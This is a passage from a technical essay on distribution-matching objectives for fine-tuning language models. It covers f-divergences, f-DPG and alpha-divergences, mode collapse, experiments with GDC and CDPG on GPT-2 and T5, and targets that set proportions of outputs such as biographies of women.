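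An ordinary language model could match this target easily, because its choice of second letter can depend on the first. It can't match every target, though, because it has a finite number of parameters, and for some targets the correct next-token probabilities are too hard to compute.

### A family of measures

All three measures in the table are f-divergences. An f-divergence is defined by a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

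D_f(π‖p) = Σₓ p(x) · f( π(x)/p(x) ).

Setting f(t) to −ln t gives the forward KL, setting it to t ln t gives the reverse KL, and setting it to ½|1 − t| gives total variation. Setting it to t ln(2t/(t + 1)) + ln(2/(t + 1)) gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences from π and from p to an equal mixture of the two (many texts halve it). In the "AA" and "BB" example, this divergence is 0.43 for both the first and last policies and slightly worse, at 0.45, for the middle one.

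If the target p gives every text nonzero probability, the ratio π(x)/p(x) averages 1 under p. Because f is convex, the average of f(π(x)/p(x)) is at least f of the average ratio, so D_f is at least f(1) = 0.

The sum leaves out any text to which the target gives zero probability, so the definition needs an extra term for these texts. This term is the policy's total probability of producing them, multiplied by a weight that depends on f. The weight is 0 for forward KL, ½ for total variation, ln 2 for Jensen–Shannon and infinite for reverse KL.

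Forward KL still penalises forbidden texts indirectly, because any probability they receive is missing from the permitted ones. Let π(A) be the policy's total probability of permitted texts, and let π_A be the policy restricted to those texts and renormalised. Then

KL(p‖π) = −ln π(A) + KL(p‖π_A).

The penalty for breaking the rule is 0.105 nats for a policy that breaks it 10% of the time and 0.69 nats for one that breaks it half the time. The first policy in the table incurs no other penalty, since its valid outputs are in the right proportions.

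Reverse KL is useless for a target with a pointwise constraint, because it is infinite whenever the policy gives any probability to a forbidden text. A standard language model gives every token some probability, so it gives some to every forbidden text. A policy that breaks the rule once in a billion outputs therefore has the same infinite reverse KL as one that always breaks it. KL-penalised RL avoids the problem because its target, a(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, makes failures less likely but still possible.

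### One training algorithm for every f-divergence

In their 2023 paper on f-divergences, Go and colleagues proved that a single gradient formula covers the whole family:

∇D_f(π‖p) = average of f′( π(x)/p(x) ) · ∇ln π(x) under π,

where f′ is the derivative of f. For a target that gives every text some probability, the proof takes three steps:

1. Only π depends on the policy's parameters, so the gradient of p(x)·f(π(x)/p(x)) is p(x)·f′(π(x)/p(x))·∇π(x)/p(x).
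2. The two factors of p(x) cancel, leaving f′(π(x)/p(x))·∇π(x).
3. Since ∇π(x) = π(x)·∇ln π(x), summing over all texts gives an average over the policy's own samples.

For forbidden texts, f′ takes the value defined above. The theorem requires that the set of texts the policy can produce either stays fixed during training or always includes every text the target can produce. Standard language models meet both conditions.

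The resulting algorithm, f-DPG, samples texts from the policy and multiplies each gradient ∇ln π(x) by the pseudo-reward −f′(π(x)/p(x)). It reduces to DPG with forward KL, and to KL-penalised RL with reverse KL and the target implied by a reward. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon need an estimate of Z, because their pseudo-rewards depend on how p(x) compares with π(x). In the two KL cases, Z only rescales or shifts the pseudo-rewards.

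The table gives the pseudo-rewards in terms of the ratio R = p(x)/π(x). The KL and Jensen–Shannon formulas include a constant that makes them zero at R = 1. Like a baseline, this constant doesn't change the average gradient.

| Measure | Pseudo-reward | R = 1,000 | R = 2 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.001 | R = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | R − 1 | 999 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.999 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | ln R | 6.9 | 0.69 | −0.69 | −6.9 | −∞ |
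| Total variation | ½ if R > 1, −½ if R < 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ln((1 + R)/2) | 6.2 | 0.41 | −0.29 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

All four measures reward texts that the policy produces too rarely and penalise those it produces too often. They differ in how large the reward or penalty is when the ratio is extreme.

Forward KL responds most strongly to texts that the policy makes too unlikely. Suppose every text must contain "amazing", a word that appears in one base-model text in a thousand and already appears in half of the policy's texts. A typical success then has a ratio of about 2 and a pseudo-reward of 1. But some texts with the word may still be as unlikely under the policy as they were under the base model. If the policy samples one of these, its ratio is 1,000, and it counts as much as 999 typical successes. It would count as much as 15 typical successes with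 Jensen–Shannon, and as much as one with total variation.

Reverse KL penalises texts most strongly when the target gives them very low probability. The large negative pseudo-rewards push the policy away from these texts, which can leave it concentrated on the target's most probable regions.

Total variation ignores the size of the error. This protects it from outliers, but when the policy is nearly right, texts with ratios of 1.01 and 0.99 still get opposite pseudo-rewards of full size. Go and colleagues saw this effect in a debiasing task where the base model started close to the target. The gradients were noisy, and training stopped short of the target. Jensen–Shannon limits the penalty for texts the policy overproduces, and its reward for neglected texts grows only logarithmically.

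### Interpolating between the two KLs

Developers may want a measure between the two extremes. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski and colleagues train with α-divergences, a family of f-divergences with

f(t) = (t^α − αt − (1 − α)) / (α(α − 1)), for α between 0 and 1.

The divergence approaches the forward KL as α goes to 0 and the reverse KL as α goes to 1. At α = ½ it is proportional to the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The pseudo-reward is

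(R^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α).

At α = ½, a ratio of 1,000 gives a pseudo-reward of 61, compared with 999 for forward KL and 6.9 for reverse KL.

For any α below 1, the divergence from a filtered target is finite, so a developer can get close to reverse KL without reaching infinity. The same paper proves that the divergence then splits into two parts:

D_α(π‖p) = (1 − π(A)^α) / (α(1 − α)) + π(A)^α · D_α(π_A‖p).

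The first part penalises forbidden outputs. The second measures how far the permitted outputs are from the right proportions. As α approaches 1, the first part grows without limit while the second stays finite.

Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate this with three possible outputs. A verifier accepts the first and third, and the target gives each of them 50%.

| Policy's probabilities (correct, wrong, correct) | α → 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
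|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 34%, 33% | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 | 34.1 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 10.3 |
| 1%, 10%, 89% | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.78 | 10.6 |

The first policy is wrong a third of the time but balances the two correct answers. It scores best near forward KL and worst from α = 0.9 upwards. At α = 0.99, the third policy scores almost as well as the second, although it almost never gives one of the correct answers.

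The pseudo-reward changes in the same way. At α = 0.999, the term R^(1−α) is 1.007 for a correct answer with a ratio of 1,000, 1.0007 for one with a ratio of 2, and 0 for a wrong answer. All correct answers get almost the same reward, however much the policy underweights some of them. Training becomes nearly identical to REINFORCE with the verifier's score as the reward, which does not penalise the policy for dropping all but one correct answer.

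Training was unstable at α = 0.5 and below without a cap on the pseudo-reward. In the paper's theorem-proving experiments, low values of α preserved more variety in the proofs, while high values made single attempts more accurate.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Go and colleagues compared forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon on the same targets, mostly with the smallest GPT-2. They measured each trained policy with several divergences, including those it had not been trained to minimise.

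On the sentiment task, whose target strongly favours positive texts, minimising reverse KL gave by far the lowest reverse KL and the most positive texts, but it did not reduce the other three divergences. Training with each of the other three objectives reduced all four, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

The required-word tasks used "amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" and "Wikileaks". The researchers tried both a filtered target and the softer target of KL-penalised RL, and used reverse KL only with the softer one.

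| Measure minimised | Sentiment: overlap between samples | Sentiment: perplexity | Required words: share of texts with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.62 | 58.9 | 45% |
| Total variation | 0.65 | 59.5 | 60% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.64 | 59.7 | 66% |
| Reverse KL | 0.70 | 53.2 | 60% |

The overlap score, Self-BLEU, is higher when a model's texts share more word sequences. A separate small language model calculated the perplexity, and lower values suggest more fluent text. Reverse KL therefore gave the most fluent but most repetitive texts on the sentiment task, as expected from a policy that covers only part of its target. Diversity did not differ significantly on the required-word tasks. The word shares varied widely, with reported spreads of 9 to 20 percentage points, so the ranking of the top three is uncertain.

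For summarisation, the researchers trained T5, an encoder-decoder language model, on news articles. A summary passed the filter if it named at least four people, places or other entities and all of them appeared in the article. They averaged the divergence over articles, as conditional DPG does. Training increased the number of entities that matched the article and brought the summaries closer to human-written ones, even though it used no human-written summaries. Minimising Jensen–Shannon divergence again brought the model closer to the target than minimising forward KL.

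Go and colleagues tested scaling by repeating the sentiment task with versions of GPT-2 from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models received higher rewards under every measure, while the ranking of the measures stayed roughly the same. They expected this to hold for even larger models, but their largest model is tiny by 2026 standards, and they tested scaling on only one task.

### Why forward KL lost on its own terms

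On the required-word tasks, policies trained with forward KL ended up further from the target than all the others, even when measured in forward KL, where one might expect them to do best. Go and colleagues had tuned the training settings for forward KL and reused them for the other measures, so the comparison should have favoured it.

A policy's inability to represent the target cannot explain this. The policy with the lowest forward KL does at least as well on that measure as any other, so training must have failed to reach it. Go and colleagues attribute the failure to the variance of the pseudo-rewards, which can jump from 1 to 999 when the policy samples a text to which it gives far too little probability.

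They tested this with a target that the policy could certainly match, by training a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews to recover the original GPT-2, which has the same architecture. All the measures have the same optimum in this case, yet forward KL still lagged far behind the rest, and the policy trained with it even moved further from the target in total variation distance. Reverse KL made the texts less varied at first, but the policy later recovered and covered the whole target. The choice of measure can therefore affect training even when it doesn't change the optimum.

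On the "amazing" task, batches of 2,048 texts reduced the noise, but forward KL still did worse than the other measures. f-DPG samples from the current policy, as the first version of DPG did, rather than from a separate proposal distribution. The results therefore show only that forward KL is hard to minimise with the policy's own samples, and it may still be the right goal.

### Does reverse KL cause mode collapse?

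Models trained with reinforcement learning and a verifier often become more accurate but less varied. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to using reverse KL to fit a policy of limited flexibility to the filtered target, as in the "AA" and "BB" example. They consider the target itself sound because it keeps every correct answer that the base model can produce.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the lack of variety comes from the target. They find that even a perfectly trained policy would often have little variety. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers that are equally likely under the base model makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as probable under the target. When correct answers have equal rewards, the target keeps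 the base model's ratios between them, so rare ones stay rare.

They also dispute that reverse KL is inherently mode-seeking. When they fitted a bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, minimising reverse KL placed the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL spread it across both. When they instead fitted a flexible distribution with a separate probability for each outcome, minimising either measure recovered both peaks. They argue that large language models resemble the flexible case.

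When a rarer answer has a higher reward than a common one, β determines which is more likely under the target. In one simulation, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one a reward of 1. Their log-probabilities under the base model differed by 1.9, so the two should be equally likely under the target at β = 0.25/1.9 ≈ 0.13. Under the trained policy, the common answer was more likely at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10.

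Some developers hope to preserve variety by reversing the penalty, so that it uses KL(a‖π) instead of KL(π‖a). GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the target to

p(x) = β · a(x) / (Λ − r(x)),

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the four-text world with β = 0.910, texts about singing would make up 56.9% of this target, compared with 56.3% of the usual one. Answers with equal rewards still keep their base-model ratio. For rewards in general, training with the reversed penalty also doesn't minimise the forward KL from any fixed target, so arguments about mass-covering don't carry over to it.

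*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims the opposite, that the usual penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows that the optimal policy gives every output a nonzero probability, provided the base model does. This is a much weaker property than variety, because an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ satisfies it but will never appear in practice.

The target explains collapse well when rewards differ and β is small. With equal rewards, it explains why rare answers stay rare, but not why a policy would lose answers that the base model produces regularly. In one of their own experiments, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to output a random choice of 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. With the ordinary objective, all but one run collapsed to a single answer. Most of these settled on 1, which the base model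 preferred. If that preference was strong, a policy that matched the target would also answer 1 almost every time. But the runs that settled on 2 cannot have matched the target, because 1 is more likely under it.

One possible reason is that the objective J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖p) may penalise a collapsed policy only slightly, even when the target p is not collapsed. Suppose the target produces 1 and 2 in a ratio of 9 to 1, and β is 0.001. Always answering 1 lowers J by only 0.0001, and always answering 2 lowers it by 0.0023, while a correct answer earns a reward of 1. With penalties this small, noise in training can determine the outcome. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising expected reward, and that the KL penalty merely opposes it.

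GX-Chen and colleagues try to prevent collapse by changing the target. They raise the reward of each good but unlikely answer y by β · ln(a(z)/a(y)), where z is a good answer with high probability under the base model. If y and z originally had the same reward, they become equally probable under the target. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. These runs still minimised reverse KL, so reverse KL does not make collapse inevitable. However, equalising the probabilities of individual texts also makes clumsy rewordings of good answers more likely.

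The sentiment experiment is the best evidence that the measure matters as well as the target. All four objectives had the same target, so the target cannot explain why reverse KL gave the most repetitive texts. When the policy could certainly match the target, training it with reverse KL recovered the target's variety. How much reverse KL contributes to collapse in practice may therefore depend on how closely a large model can match its target, which neither paper measures.

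The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives the measure a larger role, stating that the KL penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimises. Kruszewski and colleagues say they have not separated the measure's effect on the best policy the model can reach from its effect on how training proceeds. For future work, they propose an experiment that starts with a low α and raises it gradually. If the final policy is more varied than one trained with a high α throughout, the course of training matters; if the two are equally varied, the difference lies in the best reachable policy.

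## Does a matched model keep the pretrained model's fluency and diversity?

Fine-tuning can teach a model to meet a new requirement while damaging its other abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A minimal-KL target should limit the damage, because it differs from the base model only as much as needed to meet the requirements. But a trained policy only approximates its target, so experiments are needed to measure how much fluency and diversity it keeps. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and compare reinforcement learning to generation with distributional control (GDC) and its conditional version.

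### Seventeen requirements on GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 on 17 pointwise constraints, one at a time. Nine required the text to contain a specific word, such as "Paris" or "Wikileaks". Four required at least one word from a list about kitchens, fantasy, politics or computers. The last four required a classifier to label the text positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait.

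They compared four methods on each task:

- GDC trains towards the filtered target, with P(x) = a(x)·b(x).
- Plain REINFORCE maximises the share of texts that pass the test b(x) and ignores the base model.
- A second version of REINFORCE maximises the average of P(x) itself.
- Penalised PPO is KL-penalised RL with b(x) as the reward.

Besides the share of passing texts and KL(π‖a), they measured two kinds of repetition. Distinct-1 is the number of different tokens in a text divided by its length, so it falls when tokens repeat. Self-BLEU-5 measures how much a model's texts overlap with one another, using sequences of up to five words.

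The "very positive" task shows why both are needed. Plain REINFORCE generated varied texts, but each repeated words such as "beautiful" and "quality" many times. REINFORCE on P(x) generated the same fluent sentence, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!", in all 10,000 samples. Penalised PPO generated that sentence 4,418 times and another one 3,560 times, so two sentences made up about 80% of its output. None of the GDC samples in the paper's comparison appeared more than once.

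Across all 17 tasks, plain REINFORCE reached high compliance early, but it moved very far from GPT-2 and lost both kinds of diversity. REINFORCE on P(x) had the highest Self-BLEU of the three alternatives to GDC. Penalised PPO had slightly higher compliance than GDC, but less diversity and much less stable training. GDC stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best diversity overall. It also came closest to the filtered target, which is less surprising because none of the other methods was trained to match it.

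### Why P(x) makes a poor reward

GDC and the second version of REINFORCE use the same score. The distributional policy gradient (DPG) divides this score by π(x), but REINFORCE doesn't, so REINFORCE's best policy always outputs the text with the highest score.

Khalifa and colleagues point out that P(x) is in one respect a worse reward than the plain test b(x). Many texts tie for the highest value of b(x), so a policy can maximise it and still produce varied text. P(x), the product a(x)·b(x), typically has a single maximum, which is the text GPT-2 is most likely to write among those that pass the test. The sentence about journalism looks like a stock appeal from a news site, the kind of text that GPT-2 would give an unusually high probability.

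The rewards are probably also too small. If GPT-2 gives each token a probability of about 5%, a text of 25 tokens has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³³. Almost every reward is then close to zero, and a single predictable sentence can outweigh everything else in a batch. DPG avoids this by dividing P(x) by π(x), which is about as small, so the result is of ordinary size. When the required word was "Wikileaks", the eight samples that the paper prints for REINFORCE on P(x) are ordinary, varied texts without the word, as if training had barely changed the model.

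### Did GDC stay closer by complying less?

GDC's average compliance was below 100% but still rising when training stopped. The paper's main text gives the training length as 30,000 steps, while the appendix lists 3,000.

The comparison is harder to interpret because a policy that breaks the rule more often can stay closer to the base model. If "amazing" appears in 0.1% of GPT-2's texts, a policy that uses it half the time can have a KL divergence from GPT-2 as low as 2.8 nats. At 90% the minimum is 5.9 nats, and at 100% it is 6.9. Some of GDC's advantage in KL divergence and diversity may therefore come from following the rule less often than the other methods do.

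Khalifa and colleagues removed this effect in one analysis by keeping, for each method and task, 4,000 texts that met the requirement and counting how often each token occurred. GDC's texts still had the widest vocabulary. Penalised PPO lacked diversity across samples in 5 of the 17 tasks, so its near-total collapse on "very positive" was not typical.

The training settings also favoured GDC. It used batches of 2,048 texts, while plain REINFORCE and PPO used 256, so it trained on eight times as many texts over the same number of steps. The larger batches probably helped compliance, since Korbak and colleagues later had trouble training GDC on small batches without a baseline. They might also have made PPO more stable, but they would not have fixed plain REINFORCE, because a collapsed policy can still earn the maximum reward however accurate the gradient estimate is.

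The 2022 paper repeated the comparison on six pointwise tasks: the words "amazing" and "WikiLeaks", word lists for politics and science, and positive and negative sentiment. Again, plain REINFORCE met the constraints quickly but lost the most diversity, PPO lost some diversity and trained unstably, and GDC kept the texts varied. The result held in a second set of runs, but the base model was the same small GPT-2, and two of the four researchers had also worked on the original study.

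### Fluency compared with other control methods

Khalifa and colleagues also compared GDC with two methods that control sentiment without reinforcement learning. PPLM adjusts GPT-2's internal activations while it generates a text. CTRL is a 1.63-billion-parameter model trained to follow control codes such as a review rating. Each method continued short openings such as "The pizza", for a total of 500 texts per sentiment. The researchers measured fluency as the texts' perplexity under a separate small GPT-2.

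| Method | Positive task: success | Positive task: perplexity | Negative task: success | Negative task: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDC | 56% | 13.5 | 51% | 13.6 |
| PPLM | 52% | 29.3 | 14% | 27.7 |
| CTRL, same sampling settings | 28% | 76.5 | 16% | 82.1 |
| CTRL, its own recommended settings | 78% | 26.8 | 44% | 28.5 |

GDC had by far the lowest perplexity, although it had trained without any openings. But the model used to measure perplexity was a GPT-2 of the same size as GDC's base model, which favours text that resembles GPT-2's and puts CTRL at a disadvantage. Predictable writing can also lower perplexity. On the positive task, GDC's text was slightly less diverse than PPLM's, with a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.95 compared with 0.92.

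GDC was not clearly better at control either. With its recommended settings, CTRL produced positive text far more often, though Khalifa and colleagues note that its texts tend to turn into product reviews.

### Translation, summaries and code

KL divergence and repetition are indirect signs of quality. For tasks with a prompt, researchers can check more directly whether the model still does its job. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) does this for conditional DPG (CDPG), comparing it with plain REINFORCE, penalised PPO and a version of DPG that uses one constant Z for all prompts. Each task used 5,000 prompts for training and 5,000 others for testing. All methods used the same batch size, which removes one weakness of the GPT-2 comparison.

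In the translation task, T5-small had to turn English number words into digits in French, so that "two" became "2" instead of "deux". The original model did this in 0.6% of its translations. CDPG raised the share to 70% with almost no loss in BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human translations. A small loss was unavoidable because the human translations hardly ever used digits.

Plain REINFORCE also met the requirement, but it did so by filling its translations with long strings of digits. Its BLEU-4 score fell sharply. Penalised PPO barely changed the model. Even CDPG sometimes met the requirement by writing worse French. For example, it used the digit 1 for both uses of "one" when translating a description of two power plants, "one planned in Morocco and one in Turkey".

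The summarisation task used T5-small and the same filter on named people, places and other entities as the later f-divergence experiments. CDPG was the only method that steadily approached its target. Its summaries named more entities, a larger share of which appeared in the article, and included more of the entities in the human-written summaries. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with those human summaries, also rose.

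The gain in ROUGE-L is surprising, because matching a target does not usually improve a model beyond the stated requirement. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the original T5 mentioned fewer correct entities than human writers do, and that the requirement happened to correct this. If so, the gain is due to a well-chosen requirement. Plain REINFORCE, given the same requirement, packed its summaries with names, many of them irrelevant or invented, and its ROUGE-L fell. PPO again stayed very close to the original model.

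In a code generation experiment, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters completed Python functions from their names and arguments. CDPG raised the share that compiled from about 40% to about 65%. In a separate run that required functions to follow Python's style guide, it reduced the number of violations, which had averaged 4 per function. Function length and syntax tree size stayed about the same, so CDPG had not switched to easier programs. Plain REINFORCE did switch, writing shorter functions with fewer chances for mistakes, and PPO wrote simple functions with severe repetition. The compile check covers only syntax, and nobody tested whether the functions did anything useful.

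CDPG estimates Z separately for each prompt. A version with a constant Z did much worse on summaries, where its divergence from the target began to rise again after about 500 epochs. The gap was much smaller on code, especially on the compilation task. These results are consistent with the argument for estimating Z per prompt, because Z varied more between prompts for summaries than for code.

### Was the penalty set fairly?

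On different tasks, penalised PPO changed T5 too little and GPT-Neo too much. Its settings may partly explain this. Both the GPT-2 study and the CDPG study started β at 0.2 for every task, then adjusted it to target a KL divergence of 6.0 from the base model, raising β when the divergence was higher and lowering it when the divergence was lower.

The divergence a task needs varies widely. The table compares three tasks, treating the base model's success rate as the same for every prompt.

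| Task | Success rate of base model | KL from base needed for full success, in nats | Success rate of PPO's target at β = 0.2 | Outcome with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wikileaks" | 0.008% | 9.4 | 1.2% | None of the eight printed samples had the word |
| Digits in translations | 0.6% | 5.1 | 47% | Almost no improvement |
| Code that compiles | 40% | 0.9 | 99% | Simple, repetitive functions |

For "Wikileaks", the initial β was so high that even a perfectly trained policy would rarely have used the word. A KL target of 6.0 would also have limited the word to about 70% of texts. PPO's failure on this task is therefore weak evidence about how KL-penalised RL performs with a suitable β. In the translation task, the initial β allowed much more success than PPO achieved, so the shortfall more likely came from training, perhaps because so few samples received any reward.

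With code, the schedule for β may have caused the policy to collapse. The ideal policy is at most about 0.9 nats from the base model, however small β gets. A schedule with a goal of 6.0 nats would therefore keep lowering β until the penalty was too weak to prevent collapse. This is a conjecture, but repeating the run with β fixed at 0.2 would be an easy test. At that value, the ideal policy would produce compilable functions 99% of the time and keep their relative probabilities the same as in the base model.

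The experiments thus compare distribution matching with only one configuration of PPO, so they don't show how it compares with the best that a KL penalty can do. The case against maximising reward with no penalty is much stronger. Plain REINFORCE degraded the output in all three conditional tasks, each time in a way that its reward did not measure.

### What these tests reveal about forgetting

KL divergence from the base model is an imperfect measure of retained ability. It is zero for a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, so a low value means little unless the policy also meets the requirement. Policies with the same divergence can also be damaged to different degrees. Suppose GPT-2 writes a certain sentence once in 1,000 texts. A policy that always writes this sentence has lost all its variety, and its divergence from GPT-2 is 6.9 nats. GPT-2 perfectly filtered for a word that occurs in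 one text in 1,000 has the same divergence, but it keeps as much variety as the requirement allows.

BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L are better evidence because they compare the outputs with human writing instead of with the base model, but they cover only the task on which the model was trained. T5 can both translate and summarise, so a translation test could have shown whether a model trained to write better summaries still translated as well as before. CDPG's objective does not guarantee this, because it averages the divergence only over training prompts, and changes to shared parameters can affect the answers to all other prompts. *RL's Razor* reports that forgetting tracks KL divergence on the new task, which suggests that keeping this divergence smaller would reduce forgetting, but the finding is a correlation.

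The models were also very small. T5-small has about 60 million parameters, roughly half as many as the smallest GPT-2, and neither was broadly trained to follow instructions, as modern assistants are. A larger model may be able to meet a requirement with less disruption to its other abilities, but it also has more abilities that could be lost.

Later work applied distribution matching to human preferences. Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIn*, observe that GDC and DPG had received less attention for this purpose than methods such as direct preference optimisation, and attribute this to the high variance of their gradients. They add a self-normalised baseline and use Bayes's rule to define the target as the distribution of outputs given their reward. They report significantly better results than earlier methods on summarisation and on Anthropic's dataset of conversations about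 helpfulness and harmlessness. Such results can show that a matched model satisfies human preferences better, but the model may still have lost abilities that these comparisons do not test.

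## Can training set proportions across many outputs?

The experiments in the previous section imposed requirements on single texts. A requirement such as "half of all biographies are about women" concerns the whole collection, and a fixed reward for single texts cannot state it. Suppose developers train a model to maximise its average reward, and let s be the share of its biographies that are about women. The average reward is

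s · (average reward for women) + (1 − s) · (average reward for everyone else).

If biographies of women get a higher reward than other biographies, the best share of them is 100%. If they get a lower reward, it is 0%, and if the rewards are equal, every share scores equally well. No fixed reward makes 50% the only best share. A KL penalty can produce an even split, but only if someone first works out the right β.

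A distributional target specifies the desired share directly, and the pseudo-reward p(x)/π(x) changes with the policy π. If the target is for 50% of outputs to be about women but 80% are, the pseudo-reward is 0.63 for outputs about women and 2.5 for the rest, so training lowers the share.

Even a model that matches the target distribution perfectly does not guarantee the target proportion in a given set of outputs. The model draws each biography independently, so if the target is 50% women, a set of ten will include exactly five women only about 25% of the time.

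### Biographies of women and scientists

Khalifa and colleagues tested such targets on the small GPT-2, which they first fine-tuned on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. They used a simple rule based on pronouns to classify whether a text was about a woman, and word lists to identify four groups of professions. The table gives the distance from the goals as the square root of the summed squared errors, in percentage points.

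| Experiment | Goals | Base model | After training | Distance from goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% | 13.3 |
| Science, art, business, sports | 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 1.5%, 10.9%, 10.9%, 19.5% | 20.1%, 31.6%, 10.2%, 11.9% | 21.7 |
| Only sports, half women | 100%, 50% | 17.5%, 7.4% | 92.9%, 31.9% | 19.4 |
| Only art, half women | 100%, 50% | 11.4%, 7.4% | 88.6%, 36.6% | 17.6 |
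| Only business, half women | 100%, 50% | 10.1%, 7.4% | 82.4%, 37.7% | 21.5 |
| Only science, half women | 100%, 50% | 1.2%, 7.4% | 74.7%, 28.8% | 33.0 |

Every share moved towards its goal, including the two that had to fall. But no experiment brought the share of women above 38%, and the rarest profession ended furthest from its goals.

The features are also cruder than their names suggest. The word "student" counts as science and "player" as sports. One printed biography introduces an actress and beauty pageant contestant, then calls the same person "he", and the researchers' table does not mark it as being about a woman.

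### Was the target wrong, or the training unfinished?

A policy can fall short of the goals because the coefficients λ define a target with the wrong averages, or because training doesn't bring the policy to that target. The stopping rule for fitting λ allows the target to be up to 10 points from the goals, so any shortfall beyond 10 points must come from training. Ignoring sampling error, training therefore accounts for at least 3.3 points of the shortfall in the experiment on women alone and at least 23 points in the one on scientists.

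In the experiment on women alone, λ may be the larger problem. If the search for λ started at zero and stopped as soon as the rule allowed, even a perfectly trained policy would have reached only about 40%. The researchers measured 36.7%. A stricter stopping rule would have needed little extra computation, because the search reuses the same sampled texts.

Sampling error is a further problem for the biographies of scientists. The researchers fitted λ with 20,000 texts from the base model. About 240 of these were about scientists, and only about 18 were about women scientists if women are as rare there as in the model's other biographies. With so few texts, the target's share of women among scientists would typically be off by about six percentage points.

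The sampling method may also affect the measured share. The researchers measured the base model's 7% on texts drawn with nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. These texts do not follow the model's exact distribution, and a rare "she" may be among the discarded tokens.

### Gender and religion with other divergences

Go and colleagues repeated the task of writing only about science, with half of the texts about women, using each of the four measures of mismatch in f-DPG. The other three measures all did better than forward KL, which Khalifa and colleagues had used. Reverse KL did best and came closest to the requirement on science, although its texts appeared less varied. The difficulty of minimising forward KL therefore probably caused part of the shortfall in the original experiment.

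Their other debiasing task used a score instead of a yes-or-no feature. A classifier rated, from 0 to 1, the regard that GPT-2's sentences expressed for a religious group. The average was 0.568 for prompts about Christians and 0.385 for prompts about Muslims. The researchers set 0.568 as the required average for Muslims and trained towards the corresponding exponential target.

Averaged over the four measures, training raised the ratio between the two scores from 0.677 to 0.801. This puts the new score for Muslims at about 0.455, which closes a little under 40% of the gap. An average score can rise because all sentences become slightly more respectful, or because a few become very positive while hostile ones remain, so we can infer little from it about individual sentences.

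### Counting categories during training

*MaD-RL*, by Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues at Meta (2026), sets target shares for a few categories of output instead of scoring whole texts. A designer chooses the categories, such as the languages in which a model might write a solution, and gives each category z a desired share P\*(z). A program assigns every output to a category.

The list leaves open which texts should appear within a category, so it is not an energy-based model of texts. A model that writes one Hindi solution over and over can match the list just as closely as a model that writes thousands of different ones. But the method needs neither λ nor Z, because it only compares P\*(z) with the policy's share of the category, P(z), which it can estimate by counting.

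The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward. To find a suitable reward, Kulkarni and colleagues start from a divergence D between the two lists of shares. Since P(z) is the total probability of all texts in category z,

∇P(z) = average of 1[x is in category z] · ∇ln π(x) under π.

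By the chain rule, an output in category z should receive the reward −∂D/∂P(z), plus any constant. The two KL divergences give P\*(z)/P(z) − 1 and ln(P\*(z)/P(z)), the same pseudo-rewards as in f-DPG but with categories in place of texts. The squared difference between the shares (L2) gives P\*(z) − P(z).

Suppose each of five languages should make up 20% of solutions, and a group of 16 contains one in Hindi and eight in English.

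| Divergence | Reward for the Hindi solution | Reward for each English solution |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.14 | −0.30 |
| Forward KL | 2.20 | −0.60 |
| Reverse KL | 1.16 | −0.92 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.37 | −0.18 |

If the group contains no Hindi solution, there is nothing to reward. When 2% of the model's solutions are in Hindi, this happens in 72% of groups of 16. Small groups also bias the KL and Jensen–Shannon rewards, and GRPO rescales and clips its updates, so the method only approximates the exact gradient.

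In practice, the researchers add a reward for correct answers and a KL penalty for leaving the starting model. The argument used for KL-penalised RL then gives an ideal policy proportional to

a(x) · exp( (α·v(x) + (1 − α)·R(z)) / β ),

where a is the starting model, v(x) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, α is the weight on correctness, and R(z) is the category's reward at the optimum. This does have the form of an energy-based model, with one adjustable factor per category. But nobody can write it down before training, because R(z) depends on the policy. It also misses the requested shares slightly in most cases. If the shares matched exactly, every R(z) would be zero and nothing would hold them in place against the other two terms.

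### Languages for mathematics and code

Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to solve problems from two mathematics benchmarks in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French. They also trained it to solve problems from CodeContests, a programming benchmark, in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. The original model wrote almost everything in English or Python, so they first fine-tuned it on correct solutions in all five languages for each task.

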